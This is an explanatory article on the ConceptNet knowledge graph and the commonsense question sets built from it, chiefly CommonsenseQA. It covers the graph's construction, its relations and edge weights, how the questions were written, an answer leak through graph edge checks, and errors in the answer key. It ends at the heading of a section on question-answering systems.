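# ConceptNet and Commonsense Question Answering: What a Large Knowledge Graph Adds to Everyday Reasoning

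## How ConceptNet was built and what its relations say, 1999 to 2021

ConceptNet is a free network of general knowledge in which labelled links join words and short phrases. For example, a link labelled UsedFor runs from "net" to "catching fish". The network grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1999 and invited the public to type in facts so ordinary that hardly anyone writes them down. Researchers have since used ConceptNet to write questions that test computer programs on everyday life, and to help programs answer such questions.

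A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, also called edges, each with a start, a relation and an end. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) writes "a dog has a tail" as (dog, HasA, tail). The start and end are concepts, which in ConceptNet are words or phrases of ordinary language, usually with all their meanings lumped together. The relation comes from a fixed list of about three dozen.

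### Why programs were thought to need it

Hugo Liu and Push Singh introduced the graph under its present name. In *ConceptNet* (2004), they use "common sense" to mean the millions of basic facts that most people know. For example, a lemon is sour, to open a door you usually turn the doorknob first, and if you forget someone's birthday, they may be unhappy with you. Outside computer science, the term mostly means good judgement.

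Reading depends on such facts more than readers notice. Someone who writes "I ate some chips with my lunch" means potato chips, but a program with no information about lunch has no basis for choosing that meaning over computer chips. A program can classify "I had an awful day" as unhappy from the word "awful", but "I got fired today" contains no such word. To recognize it as bad news, the program has to connect a lost job with lost pay, and pay with food and shelter.

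The usual argument against relying on books and newspapers to teach a program everyday facts came from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers leave out what their listeners already know. Havasi, Speer and Alonso's *ConceptNet 3*, the paper on the 2007 version, gives the example of a man who says that he bought groceries but does not add that he paid with money. On this view, text most often omits the best-known facts, so people have to write them down on purpose. This was the project's founding argument, but it is also an empirical claim about text, made when programs learned from far less text than they do now.

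Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, noticed that people new to search engines type in their problem ("my cat is sick") when they need a veterinarian. Singh's program inferred that because a cat is a kind of pet and people care about their pets, the user wants the cat to be healthy. Since a veterinarian makes sick pets healthy, it concluded that the user should search for "call a veterinarian". Even this trivial inference took six background facts, including that the user is a person, and eight rules for rewriting sentences. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, once guessed that common sense consists of 30 or 60 million such items.

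### Cyc and the volunteers

The best-known earlier attempt to write down commonsense knowledge was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984. Its knowledge engineers wrote facts by hand in CycL, a formal language of logic. By 2003, according to Liu and Singh, they had over 1.6 million facts about more than 118,000 concepts. Logic lets a program make careful deductions from unambiguous premises. But before Cyc can use a sentence of ordinary prose, something has to translate it into CycL and resolve every ambiguity, which is a large part of the original problem. Cyc's full content was also not open to the public.

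Singh considered CycL for the Open Mind website but dropped it because casual visitors would not learn a formal language and its huge vocabulary. Volunteers would instead write plain English sentences that "even a child could understand". Singh also proposed that programs could reason directly over these sentences, as the sick-cat program did, without translating them into logic.

The site opened in 2000. By 2002 it offered about 25 activities, many of them fill-in-the-blank templates such as "A hammer is for ___", "Somewhere you find a bed is ___" and "The effect of eating a sandwich is ___". Others gave visitors a brief story to respond to. People who were told that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor wrote "Bob wanted to feel better", "People with colds sneeze" and "The doctor wore a stethoscope around his neck". Singh worried that templates alone would gather only the kinds of facts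 their designers had thought of, so the site also accepted free text.

About 8,000 people contributed the first 400,000 or so items. Singh sorted them with about 90 text patterns, and the largest groups were scripts and plans (14.4%), causes and functions (11.9%) and locations (10.2%). About a third matched no pattern. By 2004 the site had over 700,000 sentences from more than 14,000 contributors.

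Havasi and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which human judges rated a random sample of the volunteers' statements. The judges found three quarters of them "largely true", and 84% common enough that someone would know them by high school. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) reports an early evaluation in which judges classed only about 47% of the statements as general, such as "Dew is wet", and another 16% as specific facts, such as "Eritrea is part of Africa". The statements were therefore mostly true, but many were not common sense as Liu and Singh used the term.

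### From a sentence to a triple

The project's home page, ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, shows one complete record. A volunteer with the user name pavlos contributed the sentence "You can use an example to explain something." The record marks the phrases "an example" and "explain something", which became the two concepts in the triple (*example*, UsedFor, *explain*). It also lists the contributor, the activity on the site and a weight of 1.0. Because the record keeps the original sentence, readers can check the triple against it.

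Havasi and colleagues describe how version 3 extracted relations from sentences. A program first corrected common spelling mistakes and broke up complex sentences. It then compared each sentence with an ordered list of patterns, one or more per relation. For example, a noun phrase followed by "is part of" and another noun phrase gives PartOf, and a noun phrase followed by "can" and a verb phrase gives CapableOf. Grammar software checked that each slot held the right kind of phrase. Most of this was easy because so many sentences came from templates.

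The harder step was deciding when two phrases are the same concept. Version 3 removed punctuation and minor words, cut each remaining word to its stem and put the stems in alphabetical order, so that "an endangered species of plant" became "endang plant speci". This string was used only to group variants and was never displayed. Later versions reduced words to dictionary forms, sometimes with odd results ("United States" became "unite state"), and version 5.5 stopped doing this. In that version, *drive* and *driving* are separate concepts, joined by the triple (driving, FormOf, drive), so a program that looks up *driving* has to follow this extra edge before it reaches (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license).

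Some triples came from a program rather than a person. Liu and Singh's version 2 took "A lime is a sour fruit" and extracted two facts, that a lime is a fruit and that a lime is sour. It also generalised from specific cases, so if apples, bananas and peaches are fruits and are all sweet, it recorded that fruit is sweet, even though lemons, another of Liu and Singh's examples, are sour. They accepted such exceptions because everyday facts are defaults, true in the typical case, though a triple has no slot for recording the exceptions.

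When a sentence fitted no specific relation, the program could still record that the two phrases were related. In version 2, about 1.25 million of the 1.6 million edges were generic links of this kind, and only about 400,000 had a specific relation such as UsedFor or PartOf.

### Where 21 million edges come from

Version 5.5, which the project announced in November 2016, is much larger. Speer and colleagues count over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes. About 1.5 million of the nodes are English, and 83 languages have at least 10,000 nodes each. The growth came from merging other resources into the graph:

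- Open Mind Common Sense and its sister projects in other languages
- Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, in several language editions
- "games with a purpose", online games designed to collect common knowledge from their players, such as Verbosity
- Open Multilingual WordNet, which links the English WordNet to parallel projects (WordNet is a hand-made database of word meanings from Princeton University)
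- JMDict, a Japanese dictionary
- OpenCyc, a hierarchy of categories from the Cyc project
- part of DBPedia, a collection of facts from Wikipedia's infoboxes

Wiktionary supplies 18.1 million of the 21 million edges, roughly 86%. Most of these edges record dictionary information, such as that "leaves" is a form of "leaf" or that the English word *cold* is *studený* in Czech. They help a program match the words of a question to the graph, but they do not help it work out everyday facts such as where people keep butter.

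The everyday facts come mainly from the volunteers and the games, which Speer and colleagues say give the graph much of its character. These facts, together with WordNet, OpenCyc and the other sources, make up the remaining three million or so edges. According to doc.surf's copy of the Wikipedia article *Open Mind Common Sense*, over 15,000 people contributed more than a million English facts to the project between 1999 and 2016. ConceptNet's total size is therefore a poor guide to how much it holds about ordinary life. Specific relations such as UsedFor also tend to join common words, while rarer words are connected mostly by Synonym and RelatedTo.

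### The relations

The table below follows ConceptNet's documentation, *Relations*, which Robyn Speer, the graph's maintainer, last edited in June 2019. The groups are for convenience and are not part of the graph. A single arrow runs from the start concept to the end concept. A double arrow marks a symmetric relation, where the order of the concepts does not matter.

| What the relations cover | Relations, each with an example |
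|---|---|
| Kinds, parts and properties | IsA (car → vehicle); PartOf (gearshift → car); HasA (bird → wing); MadeOf (bottle → plastic); HasProperty (ice → cold); DefinedAs (peace → absence of war); CreatedBy (cake → bake); SymbolOf (red → fervor) |
| Uses and abilities | UsedFor (bridge → cross water); CapableOf (knife → cut); ReceivesAction (button → push) |
| Places | AtLocation (butter → refrigerator); LocatedNear (chair ↔ table) |
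| Events | Causes (exercise → sweat); HasSubevent (eating → chewing); HasFirstSubevent (sleep → close eyes); HasLastSubevent (cook → clean up kitchen); HasPrerequisite (dream → sleep); MannerOf (auction → sale) |
| Wants and goals | Desires (person → love); CausesDesire (having no food → go to a store); MotivatedByGoal (compete → win); ObstructedBy (sleep → noise) |
| Likeness and contrast of meaning | Synonym (sunlight ↔ sunshine); Antonym (hot ↔ cold); SimilarTo (mixer ↔ food processor); DistinctFrom (red ↔ blue); RelatedTo (learn ↔ erudition); HasContext (astern → ship) |
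| Word forms and origins | FormOf (slept → sleep); DerivedFrom (pocketbook → book); EtymologicallyRelatedTo (folkmusiikki ↔ folk music); EtymologicallyDerivedFrom (dejta → date) |
| Links to other databases | ExternalURL (knowledge → DBPedia's page on knowledge) |

That makes 34 relations. Speer and colleagues gave the core set as 36 in 2017, but their printed list has only 35 because it omits HasSubevent. Adding HasSubevent and EtymologicallyDerivedFrom to that list and removing Entails, InstanceOf and SenseOf gives the 34. InstanceOf and Entails still appear in the data, but the documentation treats them as leftovers. It places InstanceOf under IsA, because everyday language rarely separates "an example of" from "a type of", and recommends moving Entails edges to MannerOf or HasPrerequisite.

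The ConceptNet documentation defines AtLocation with the place as the start concept and the thing found there as the end concept. But its examples (butter → refrigerator, Boston → Massachusetts) put the thing first and the place second, which is the correct order.

ConceptNet's relations overlap. HasA is often PartOf in reverse, LocatedNear can link a chair to a table though each could instead have an AtLocation edge to a dining room, and RelatedTo covers any positive connection whose type the data doesn't specify. ConceptNet also lacks relations for a large part of everyday knowledge, such as how much, how often and under what conditions something happens.

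### Weights

Every edge has a weight, a number that reflects how much support it has. In version 3, a triple scored one point for each person who independently entered a sentence expressing it, and other volunteers could add or subtract a point by rating it. "Dogs are a kind of animal" led the English list, with support from 101 people. Entries at zero or below were mostly nonsense, such as "A garage is for asdfghjkl".

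Once the graph had many sources, the rule for weighting facts became less clear. Quan Liu (2015) posted *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?* to the project's mailing list, and Speer replied that a fact gains weight when several people enter it or several sources contain it. A year later, in the same thread, Speer added that the amounts for each source are ad hoc and are set in the code that imports it. In 2018 another user, Dimitris Diochnos, posted the amounts for version 5.6 after checking its data and code. A volunteer's statement starts at 1.0, a Wiktionary edge at 0.25 or 1.0, and a WordNet edge at 1.0 or 2.0. Edges from Verbosity had 4,875 different weights, from 0.1 to 15.414. Diochnos asked whether any single cut-off would remove the bad edges from every source, assumed that none would, and got no reply.

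A weight of 2.0 can mean that two contributors agreed or that the edge came from WordNet. A weight of 1.0 on a volunteer fact usually means that one person entered it once. The page on ConceptNet's site listing statements from the user ian gives a fair idea of the range. "Leather is a material" has seven contributors and a weight of 4.9. Entries with a weight of 1.0 include "fixing a computer" with the subevent "breaking the computer", and a factory that is capable of "bottle many colas". Some entries are extraction errors. One IsA edge runs from "Something you associate with liberty" to "Pennsylvania" because the program treated the template's words as part of the concept.

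### Ambiguous nodes and negative facts

ConceptNet has one node, *lead*, for both the metal and the verb meaning to go in front, an example Speer and colleagues use to explain what a node is. They defend using one node for both as practical because text is ambiguous too, so a program can match a word to a node without first deciding what the word means. A more specific node can mark the part of speech, such as *lead* as a noun, but a search for *lead* also includes that node.

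When a program chains edges together, it can reach *lead* as the metal and leave it as the verb, and nothing in the graph marks the switch. Version 5.7, released in April 2019, reduced this problem for some data by giving separate meanings their own nodes. On the project's blog, Speer (2021) gives the example of the noun "sense" in WordNet's topic area of communication. This works only where the source had already separated the meanings. The volunteers' sentences had not, so the everyday part of the graph remains ambiguous.

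ConceptNet has few negative facts. Version 3 added patterns for negative sentences such as "People don't want to be hurt", which yielded about 1.8% of its English triples. Version 5 has separate relations for negatives, four of which contain data: NotDesires, NotUsedFor, NotCapableOf and NotHasProperty. The documentation's example, that a mammal is not a plant, uses the relation NotIsA, which has no data. Some negatives are written into the concepts instead. The same contributor's page has an IsA edge from "spiders" to "not insects", so a program that simply follows IsA edges would treat "not insects" as a category that includes spiders.

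A program also cannot assume that a statement is false because ConceptNet lacks it. A missing CapableOf edge between fish and walking may mean that fish cannot walk, or that no volunteer happened to mention it, and the second explanation is possible for nearly any missing edge. In the February 2020 talk *ConceptNet in Context*, Speer (2020) told users not to assume that the graph is complete, and warned that it may hold only one fact on a topic and that the fact may be wrong.

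### Language models, fine-tuning and accuracy

By the time of that talk, ConceptNet had a rival in the language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that is trained to predict text. Given part of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next or fill a gap, and training adjusts the numbers to improve these predictions. Researchers also call the numbers weights, but they are unrelated to the weights on ConceptNet's edges. Whatever the model has learned about butter and refrigerators is spread across these numbers, so there is no list of facts to read or correct.

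Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on examples of one task. For question answering, the examples are some thousands of questions with their correct answers. In 2019 Antoine Bosselut and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model on ConceptNet's triples so that it would generate new ones.

Most tests in this field are multiple-choice and scored by accuracy, the share of questions the program answers correctly. The program typically computes a number for each option and picks the option with the highest. Random guessing among five options gets 20% on average, which serves as the baseline. To measure what a knowledge graph contributes, researchers run the same program with and without the graph and take the difference in accuracy. Accuracy doesn't show how a program reached its answers, since one that has only learned which words tend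 to occur together can score as well as one that works the answers out.

Speer returned to Grice's point to argue for keeping the graph alongside language models. These models describe likely text, and statements too obvious to make are unlikely to appear in text. In the talk, Speer illustrated this with nonsense from GPT-2, a 2019 model. The argument is sound enough, but the example is weak evidence about later models.

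### Upkeep after 2020

ConceptNet 5.8 came out on 20 May 2020. Most of the work was maintenance, and the release post describes the data changes as small but significant. One change fixed a problem caused by importing Wiktionary, which can define a slur, label it as a slur and explain why nobody should use it. ConceptNet's edges didn't include the label, so a search for an ordinary word could return hateful synonyms. Speer used Wiktionary's labels to filter these out and added a manual list of edges to exclude, but acknowledged being able to check the results only in English.

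ConceptNet kept its existing English Wiktionary data because the dictionary's editors had changed their formatting and its software could no longer read the English edition. The project updated only the French and German parts, from their 2016 to their 2020 versions.

By then ConceptNet was based at Luminoso, which, according to MIT News, began essentially as a graphic interface and analytics engine for the Open Mind project. On 16 April 2021, Speer's last day there, Speer wrote on the blog that ConceptNet would continue at another address and that Speer could no longer update that copy of the site. The front page of ConceptNet's documentation was last edited on 24 May 2021.

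The version number has not changed since. A copy of the contributor's page saved in April 2026 is still headed ConceptNet 5.8, which suggests that the site was online that spring. It is unclear whether the site and its API still work at the end of 2026. In April 2019 they together handled over 250,000 queries a day.

This matters less for research than it might, because the data is free to copy. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Conceptnet5* describes one download, which includes the volunteers' raw sentences along with the graph, and in 2020 Speer advised anyone who needed every edge to download the files instead of using the server. People still build on these files. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (September 2026), a paper on judging whether one sentence follows from another, uses version 5.7. Its method keeps only the English edges, discards the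 DBPedia relations and ExternalURL, and limits the most connected nodes to their 64 best neighbours, because otherwise a word as common as "man" would appear in every piece of the graph that the program retrieves.

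## CommonsenseQA and other question sets written from the graph, from 2018

CommonsenseQA is a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five options. Researchers at Tel-Aviv University and the Allen Institute for AI built it from ConceptNet in 2018, and many systems that use ConceptNet to answer questions report their scores on it. Using the same graph to write and answer the questions could inflate those scores, by an amount that depends on how the questions were made.

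### How workers wrote the river questions

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) designed *CommonsenseQA* to have questions that people could answer without first reading a passage, and that a program could not answer just by noticing which words tend to go together. They started from the whole of ConceptNet, which they put at 32 million triples (version 5.5 had 21 million). They dropped general relations such as RelatedTo, and also IsA, because language researchers had already studied it heavily, which left 22 relations. They also dropped triples in which a concept was not English or was longer than four words, and triples whose two concepts had nearly the same spelling. This left 236,208 triples, under 1% of the total.

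Next they sorted the triples into sets of three that share a question concept and a relation, which gave about 43,000 sets. For *river* and AtLocation, one set has the answers waterfall, bridge and valley. This grouping is the main idea of the design. If the wrong options came at random from the graph, a program could find the right one by checking which option is related to rivers, but here all three are.

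Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, then wrote three questions per set. Each question had to mention the question concept and fit only one of the three answers. The first river question is where you could fill a cup by holding it upright on a sunny day (waterfall). The second is "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" (bridge). In the third, someone is crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body and wants to know where they are (valley). To separate the answers, the worker had to use facts that the three triples don't contain, such as that bridges keep people dry. Workers were also told to avoid words closely tied to the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door".

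The worker then added two more wrong options to each question. They picked one from the other concepts that have the same relation to the question concept in ConceptNet. They made up the second, aiming for something plausible that a person could still easily dismiss. The waterfall question gained pebble and mountain, and the bridge question gained stream and bottom.

Finally, a separate group of workers checked the questions. Two people saw each question and either chose an answer or marked it unanswerable, and the question was kept if at least one of them chose the intended answer. This rule is lenient, since a question could be kept even if the two checkers disagreed. Talmor and colleagues say that this step removed 15% of the questions. But they also report that 16,242 questions were written and 12,247 kept, a loss of 25%, and they don't explain the difference between the two percentages.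 Each question cost $0.33.

The number of questions then fell again. The official download page, Talmor (2021), *Question Answering Challenge Targeting Commonsense Knowledge*, gives 12,102, as do later papers. Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* calls this version 1.11 and lists a discontinued version 1.0, with 9,500 questions and only three options each. Neither page explains the drop of 145 questions, about 1% of the set. It may reflect the removal of faulty or duplicate items, but that is a guess.

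Of the 12,102 questions, 9,741 are for training, 1,221 for validation (choosing between versions of a system) and 1,140 for the final test. The test answers are not public, so researchers email their system's predictions to the makers, who score them at most once every two weeks. Many papers therefore use an "in-house split", a division of the questions with public answers that lets researchers score their own systems.

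### What the questions are about

AtLocation was the seed relation for 47.3% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, followed by Causes (17.3%), CapableOf (9.4%) and Antonym (8.5%). These four account for more than four fifths of the set, and the twelve rarest relations share about 4%. UsedFor is not in the top ten, though it is probably one of the first relations most people would think of for everyday knowledge.

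The seed relation is only a rough guide to what a question is about, because the writers never saw it. They saw a question concept and three possible answers, and asked whatever came to mind. "What do audiences clap for?" came from AtLocation but is about social convention. "Where would I not want a fox?", whose answer is a hen house, also came from AtLocation. The graph records hen houses, England and mountains as places where foxes are found, but the answer depends on what a fox does to hens.

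One PartOf question, "What would someone wear to protect themselves from a cannon?", has the answer "body armor", with "tank" among the wrong options. "Cannon" is also an old name for a piece of plate armour for the arm, which is presumably why the graph makes a cannon part of body armor. As with *lead*, one node covers both meanings. The worker saw only the words and wrote a sensible question about the gun.

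Talmor and colleagues took 100 random questions from the development set (the validation questions) and labelled the skills a person would use to answer each one, an average of 1.75 per question. Knowledge of which things are found near each other came up in 41% of the questions, cause and effect in 23%, and parts of things in 23%. Purpose came up in 18% even though UsedFor seeded so few questions, and class membership in 17% even though the filters had removed IsA. Another 15% needed a social convention, for which ConceptNet has no relation. Because the sample was only 100 questions, these shares could be off by several percentage points, up to about ten for the largest.

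About 6% of the questions have "person", "people" or "human" as their question concept. These are poor starting points for a search of the graph, because so much connects to them.

Only 122 people wrote questions for CommonsenseQA, and ten of them wrote more than 85% of the set. The wording is still fairly varied. Only 44% of the questions open with a word like "what" or "where", about 5% use a first name to set up a short story, and 7% contain "if". But ten people have habits, both in their phrasing and in the answers they prefer. A random split puts questions by the same ten writers in both training and test, so a fine-tuned model can learn those habits and score higher because of them.

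### First scores

BERT-large, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words, did best among the first systems, getting 55.9% right after fine-tuning on the training questions. OpenAI's first GPT model got 45.5%. Talmor and colleagues also tried a reading program that received 500 snippets from Google searches for every question, 100 per option. It got 32.0%, so either the snippets seldom held the useful fact or the program used them poorly.

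People scored 88.9% on CommonsenseQA. Five workers who had not written any of the questions answered each of 100 random ones, and the majority answer counted. This figure became the human benchmark, but it is a rough one. A majority vote of five people should do better than one person alone, and the sampling error with 100 questions is about six points either way. No score on 100 questions can be exactly 88.9%, so a few were presumably left out of the count, perhaps because no answer won a majority.

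Talmor and colleagues divided the questions in two ways. The random split can put one river question in the training set and another in the test set, while the other split keeps all river questions on the same side. The random split was harder, even though its test questions can share concepts with the training set. BERT-large scored 55.9% on it, against 63.6% on the split where the question concepts were new. They explain that a network that has memorized the link between "river" and "waterfall" in training then picks "waterfall" again for the next river question, where it is wrong. The random split became the official one.

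All three questions in a set contain the same three core options, and each has a different answer. A program that had seen the answers to two of the river questions could therefore get the third by elimination, without knowing anything about rivers. This follows from how the sets work, though Talmor and colleagues did not test for it.

When Talmor and colleagues replaced all four distractors with random concepts from ConceptNet, BERT-large's accuracy rose to 92.3%. Most of the difficulty of CommonsenseQA is therefore in choosing among options that are all related to the question. They reasonably took this as evidence that careful distractors are crucial. It also means that a large part of the score depends on the question writers' judgement about which of several related options is best.

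They then sorted another 100 development questions by type and worked out BERT-large's accuracy on each. Some questions belong to more than one type.

| Type of question | Share of the 100 | Accuracy | Example, with the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface clues point to the answer | 35% | 77.7% | How might a automobile get off a freeway? (exit ramp) |
| Negation or opposites | 7% | 42.8% | Where would you store a pillow case that is not in use? (drawer) |
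| Specific facts | 13% | 38.4% | How many hours are in a day? (twenty four) |
| Answer is more specific than a distractor | 31% | 35.4% | Where is a well used toy car likely to be found? (child's room) |
| Answer has to meet two conditions | 23% | 23.8% | What can you use to store a book while traveling? (suitcase) |

The model did little better than guessing on questions that set two conditions. In the last example, one of the wrong options is "library of congress", which stores books but does not travel. A score of 23.8% is only about five right answers out of just over twenty. The table supports the claim that BERT-large relied on surface clues, but the samples are too small to show that two conditions were harder for it than, say, negation.

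Talmor and colleagues extrapolated from smaller training sets and estimated that more training questions would help somewhat, bringing BERT-large to roughly 75% accuracy with 100,000 questions.

### What an edge check could give away

Four of the five options have the seed relation to the question concept: the answer, the other two members of its set, and the distractor that the worker picked from the graph. The worker made up the fifth. Suppose a program only checks whether ConceptNet has that edge for each option. If the invented option lacks the edge, the program can discard it and guess among the other four, which raises its chance of being right from 20% to 25%. If *p* is the share of questions in which the invented option lacks the edge, the program's expected accuracy is 0.25*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

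That ceiling is inferred from how the questions were made, but the dataset's makers saw the same problem. Tel-Aviv University notes on the leaderboard that using ConceptNet may help a system filter out the human-written distractor, which could reduce the task to a choice among four. Talmor cites this note in announcing that the leaderboard no longer accepts systems that use ConceptNet. Neither page gives a measurement of this effect.

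A program that guesses gains five points from this clue, but a better system could gain more. Suppose a system has accuracy *a* and its mistakes fall evenly on the four distractors, so that it chooses each one (1 − *a*)/4 of the time. If it drops the invented option and spreads those choices over the other four in proportion to how often it already chooses them, its accuracy becomes 4*a*/(3 + *a*). BERT-large would rise from 55.9% to about 63%, a gain of seven points, while a system at 90% would gain only about two. This model is rough, because systems may choose invented distractors more or less often than the others. Still, if adding ConceptNet raises a mid-range system's score by a few points, the cause could be this leak rather than better reasoning.

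*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) describes both added distractors as unconnected to the question concept in ConceptNet. If that were right, eliminating the options with no edge to the question concept would leave three, and a 33% chance of guessing correctly. Talmor and colleagues say that workers wrote only one of the two themselves, and their account is the better authority because they made the set. The 2020 paper also reports that only 74 questions fail to mention their question concept in the form that ConceptNet uses, so a program would have little trouble finding where to start in the graph.

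One of the first baselines comes close to testing what the graph reveals. This simple method uses word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, and picks the option whose vector is closest to the question's. It got 22.3% with GloVe, a set of vectors computed from text, and 29.1% with Numberbatch, a set based partly on ConceptNet. Numberbatch could exceed the 25% ceiling because that ceiling applies only to checking for one kind of edge, while Numberbatch also reflects the rest of the graph and word similarity from text. But all three kinds of trained model that the team ran with both sets of vectors did worse with Numberbatch than with GloVe, by 2.7 to 5.3 points.

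Lin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *RiddleSense*, found that for more than 80% of CommonsenseQA questions, a single ConceptNet edge joins some concept in the question to the answer. (By construction the share should be nearly 100%, so their method of picking out concepts from the text probably misses some.) The distractors mostly have such edges too, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the graph helps to choose the answer. CommonsenseQA is poorly suited to comparing ConceptNet with other sources of knowledge because its questions were written from the graph. *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021), which tests ConceptNet against a network of word associations, notes that this gives ConceptNet an inherent advantage.

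### Sets that kept the recipe and changed the writers

Two later sets follow the CommonsenseQA method closely in other languages. The first is JCommonsenseQA, about 11,200 Japanese questions that Kurihara, Kawahara and Shibata (2022) published in *JGLUE* as part of a larger group of tests for Japanese. They wrote the questions afresh because translated ones sound unnatural and carry over American assumptions. They also used each relation in both directions to make the questions more varied. Starting from the bullet train, for example, AtLocation gives station, line and railway company. Their sample question asks for the place where people get on and off a train, and has airport and port as extra distractors. Unlike a CommonsenseQA question, it doesn't name its source concept, the bullet train, but uses the ordinary Japanese word for a train.

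*mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) replaced the question writers with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT. The model wrote and polished the questions and added two distractors to each. The dataset has over 100,000 questions in eight languages: English, Japanese, Chinese, German, Portuguese, Dutch, French and Russian. It omits Spanish because ConceptNet's Spanish data was too sparse to yield enough sets of three. Each question cost $0.002, less than a hundredth of the CommonsenseQA price.

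Some of the questions show why translation would not work. One Japanese question asks which word an elderly person would use, and all five options translate into English as "me".

Sakai and colleagues also list the 22 relations they kept, whereas Talmor and colleagues never listed theirs. The two sets must differ, because 3.6% of the original questions were written from HasSubevent, which is missing from the newer list.

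GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and then tried to answer them, and people checked only the ones it got wrong. This saved money, but if the model wrote a bad question and then gave the same bad answer, the question was included as "easy" without a human check. On samples of 100 questions, majority votes of five people scored between 87% and 98%, depending on the language. GPT-4, given three worked examples, scored 81.0% on the English test questions and 48.9% on the Russian ones.

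In both sets, three options come from the graph and two do not. By the same reasoning as before, a program that can identify the starting concept could use an edge check to raise chance accuracy to 33%. Changing who invents the distractors therefore made the leak larger.

### Sets that took less from the graph

For RiddleSense, Lin, Wu and colleagues collected 5,715 riddles from websites, such as "I have five fingers but I am not alive. What am I?" (a glove). They used ConceptNet only to suggest wrong options. Each suggested concept had to be one edge away from a concept in the riddle and two edges away from the answer. Workers then chose the best candidates and added some of their own.

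Choosing the option with a direct ConceptNet edge to a concept in the question would probably do badly here, because many of the distractors have such an edge by design, while only about 30% of the correct answers do. People scored 91.33% and the best model scored 68.80%.

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021) turned question writing into a game. A player wrote a yes/no question, saw a language model's answer, and earned points if it was wrong. The game also supplied a topic from a set of 1,875 prominent ConceptNet concepts and a phrase such as "is capable of" from a list of 33 that the team had written. Players earned extra points for using these. Given "playing card" and "is capable of", one player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese".

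The rival model's first training included 73,000 questions generated automatically from ConceptNet triples. The team retrained it five times as questions came in, so that a trick that fooled it early on would stop working. Each retraining pushed players towards harder questions, and the accuracy of the strongest models on newly written questions fell from about 74% to 66% during the game.

The final set kept only 14,343 of the 144,682 questions that players wrote. People answered 94.1% of them correctly. The best model, the 11-billion-parameter Unicorn, got 70.2%. GPT-3, which was not fine-tuned on the task, got 52.9%, and random guessing would get 50%. The graph supplied only a topic, so there is no seed edge for a program to look up.

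*CommonGen* uses the graph least. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) gave programs three to five common words, such as *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, and asked for one sentence describing an ordinary scene with all of them. The word combinations came from captions of photos and videos, and ConceptNet provided only the vocabulary.

This removes the multiple-choice format and its distractors, but the score is less precise. The SPICE measure compares a sentence with ones that people wrote. The best model scored 28.86 on it, and people scored 52.43. In typical failures, the model wrote that the dog threw the frisbee.

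Lin, Zhou and colleagues also looked up their word sets in ConceptNet. About 60% of the five-word sets had almost no direct edges among their ten pairs of words, but in nearly half of the sets almost every pair was connected within two steps. About three quarters of the direct edges were general relations such as RelatedTo and IsA, from which a program could not learn who throws what.

### Faults in the answer key

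CommonsenseQA marks one of five options as correct for each question, but the answer key is not always right. One question in the error analysis asks, "Where may you be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop?" The official answer is "iowa", and "town" is marked wrong. Talmor and colleagues filed it under questions whose answer is more specific than a distractor, but "town" is also a reasonable answer.

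No one seems to have published an error rate for the whole set, but there are partial figures. *VarBench* (2024), which tests language models on varied versions of existing benchmark questions, lists 29 faulty CommonsenseQA items by number. One describes a thin film that looked fragile but was nearly "indestructible", and its wrong options include "durable", "undestroyable" and "unbreakable". Another asks who a police officer is likely to work for and marks "city" as correct, though the wording seems to call for a person.

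The item numbers run up to 1210, which is consistent with the 1,221 validation questions. If the team reviewed that set, the 29 complaints cover 2.4% of it. Some of the complaints are debatable, including the one about the police officer, since many officers do work for a city. But the team made the list while preparing questions for another purpose, so it probably also misses some faults.

The human score suggests a higher figure, because the majority vote of five people disagreed with the key on about 11% of the sample. Some of those cases will be the voters' mistakes, but a majority is unlikely to make the same careless slip. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two figures. A system scoring well above 89% on CommonsenseQA therefore agrees with the key more often than a group of people does, and some of that extra agreement may come from learning the habits of the ten main writers.

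The later sets have the same problem. Kurihara and colleagues added steps when making JCommonsenseQA because some distractors in CommonsenseQA could pass as answers, but Sakai and colleagues report that JCommonsenseQA still has such questions. Checkers removed 25% of the questions written for CommonsenseQA and 19% of those for JCommonsenseQA, but these figures don't show how many faulty questions they missed. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues trained a small model to decide each answer from the votes of human checkers. The model's answers matched the team's own hand labels on 92% of the questions it accepted, which leaves 8% wrong before further quality controls.

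Part of the trouble is that CommonsenseQA's checkers chose the best of five options and never had to say whether any of the others was also acceptable. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) has annotators judge each option separately, first on whether it is a valid answer and then on whether an average adult could be expected to know that. This should catch a case like "town". But the annotators see each option already marked as correct or incorrect and are only asked to confirm the label, which makes it easy to approve a doubtful one.

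## How question-answering systems used the graph, 2016 to 2022

To use ConceptNet in a neural network, researchers had to turn its labelled links into numbers. Between 2016 and 2022 they mostly did this in one of three ways. They used the graph to adjust word vectors, ran a second network over a small piece of the graph, or wrote the links out as text next to the question. On CommonsenseQA, running a network over the graph raised scores by up to about 5.5 points, and adding links as text raised them by two or three.

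### Word vectors adjusted with the graph

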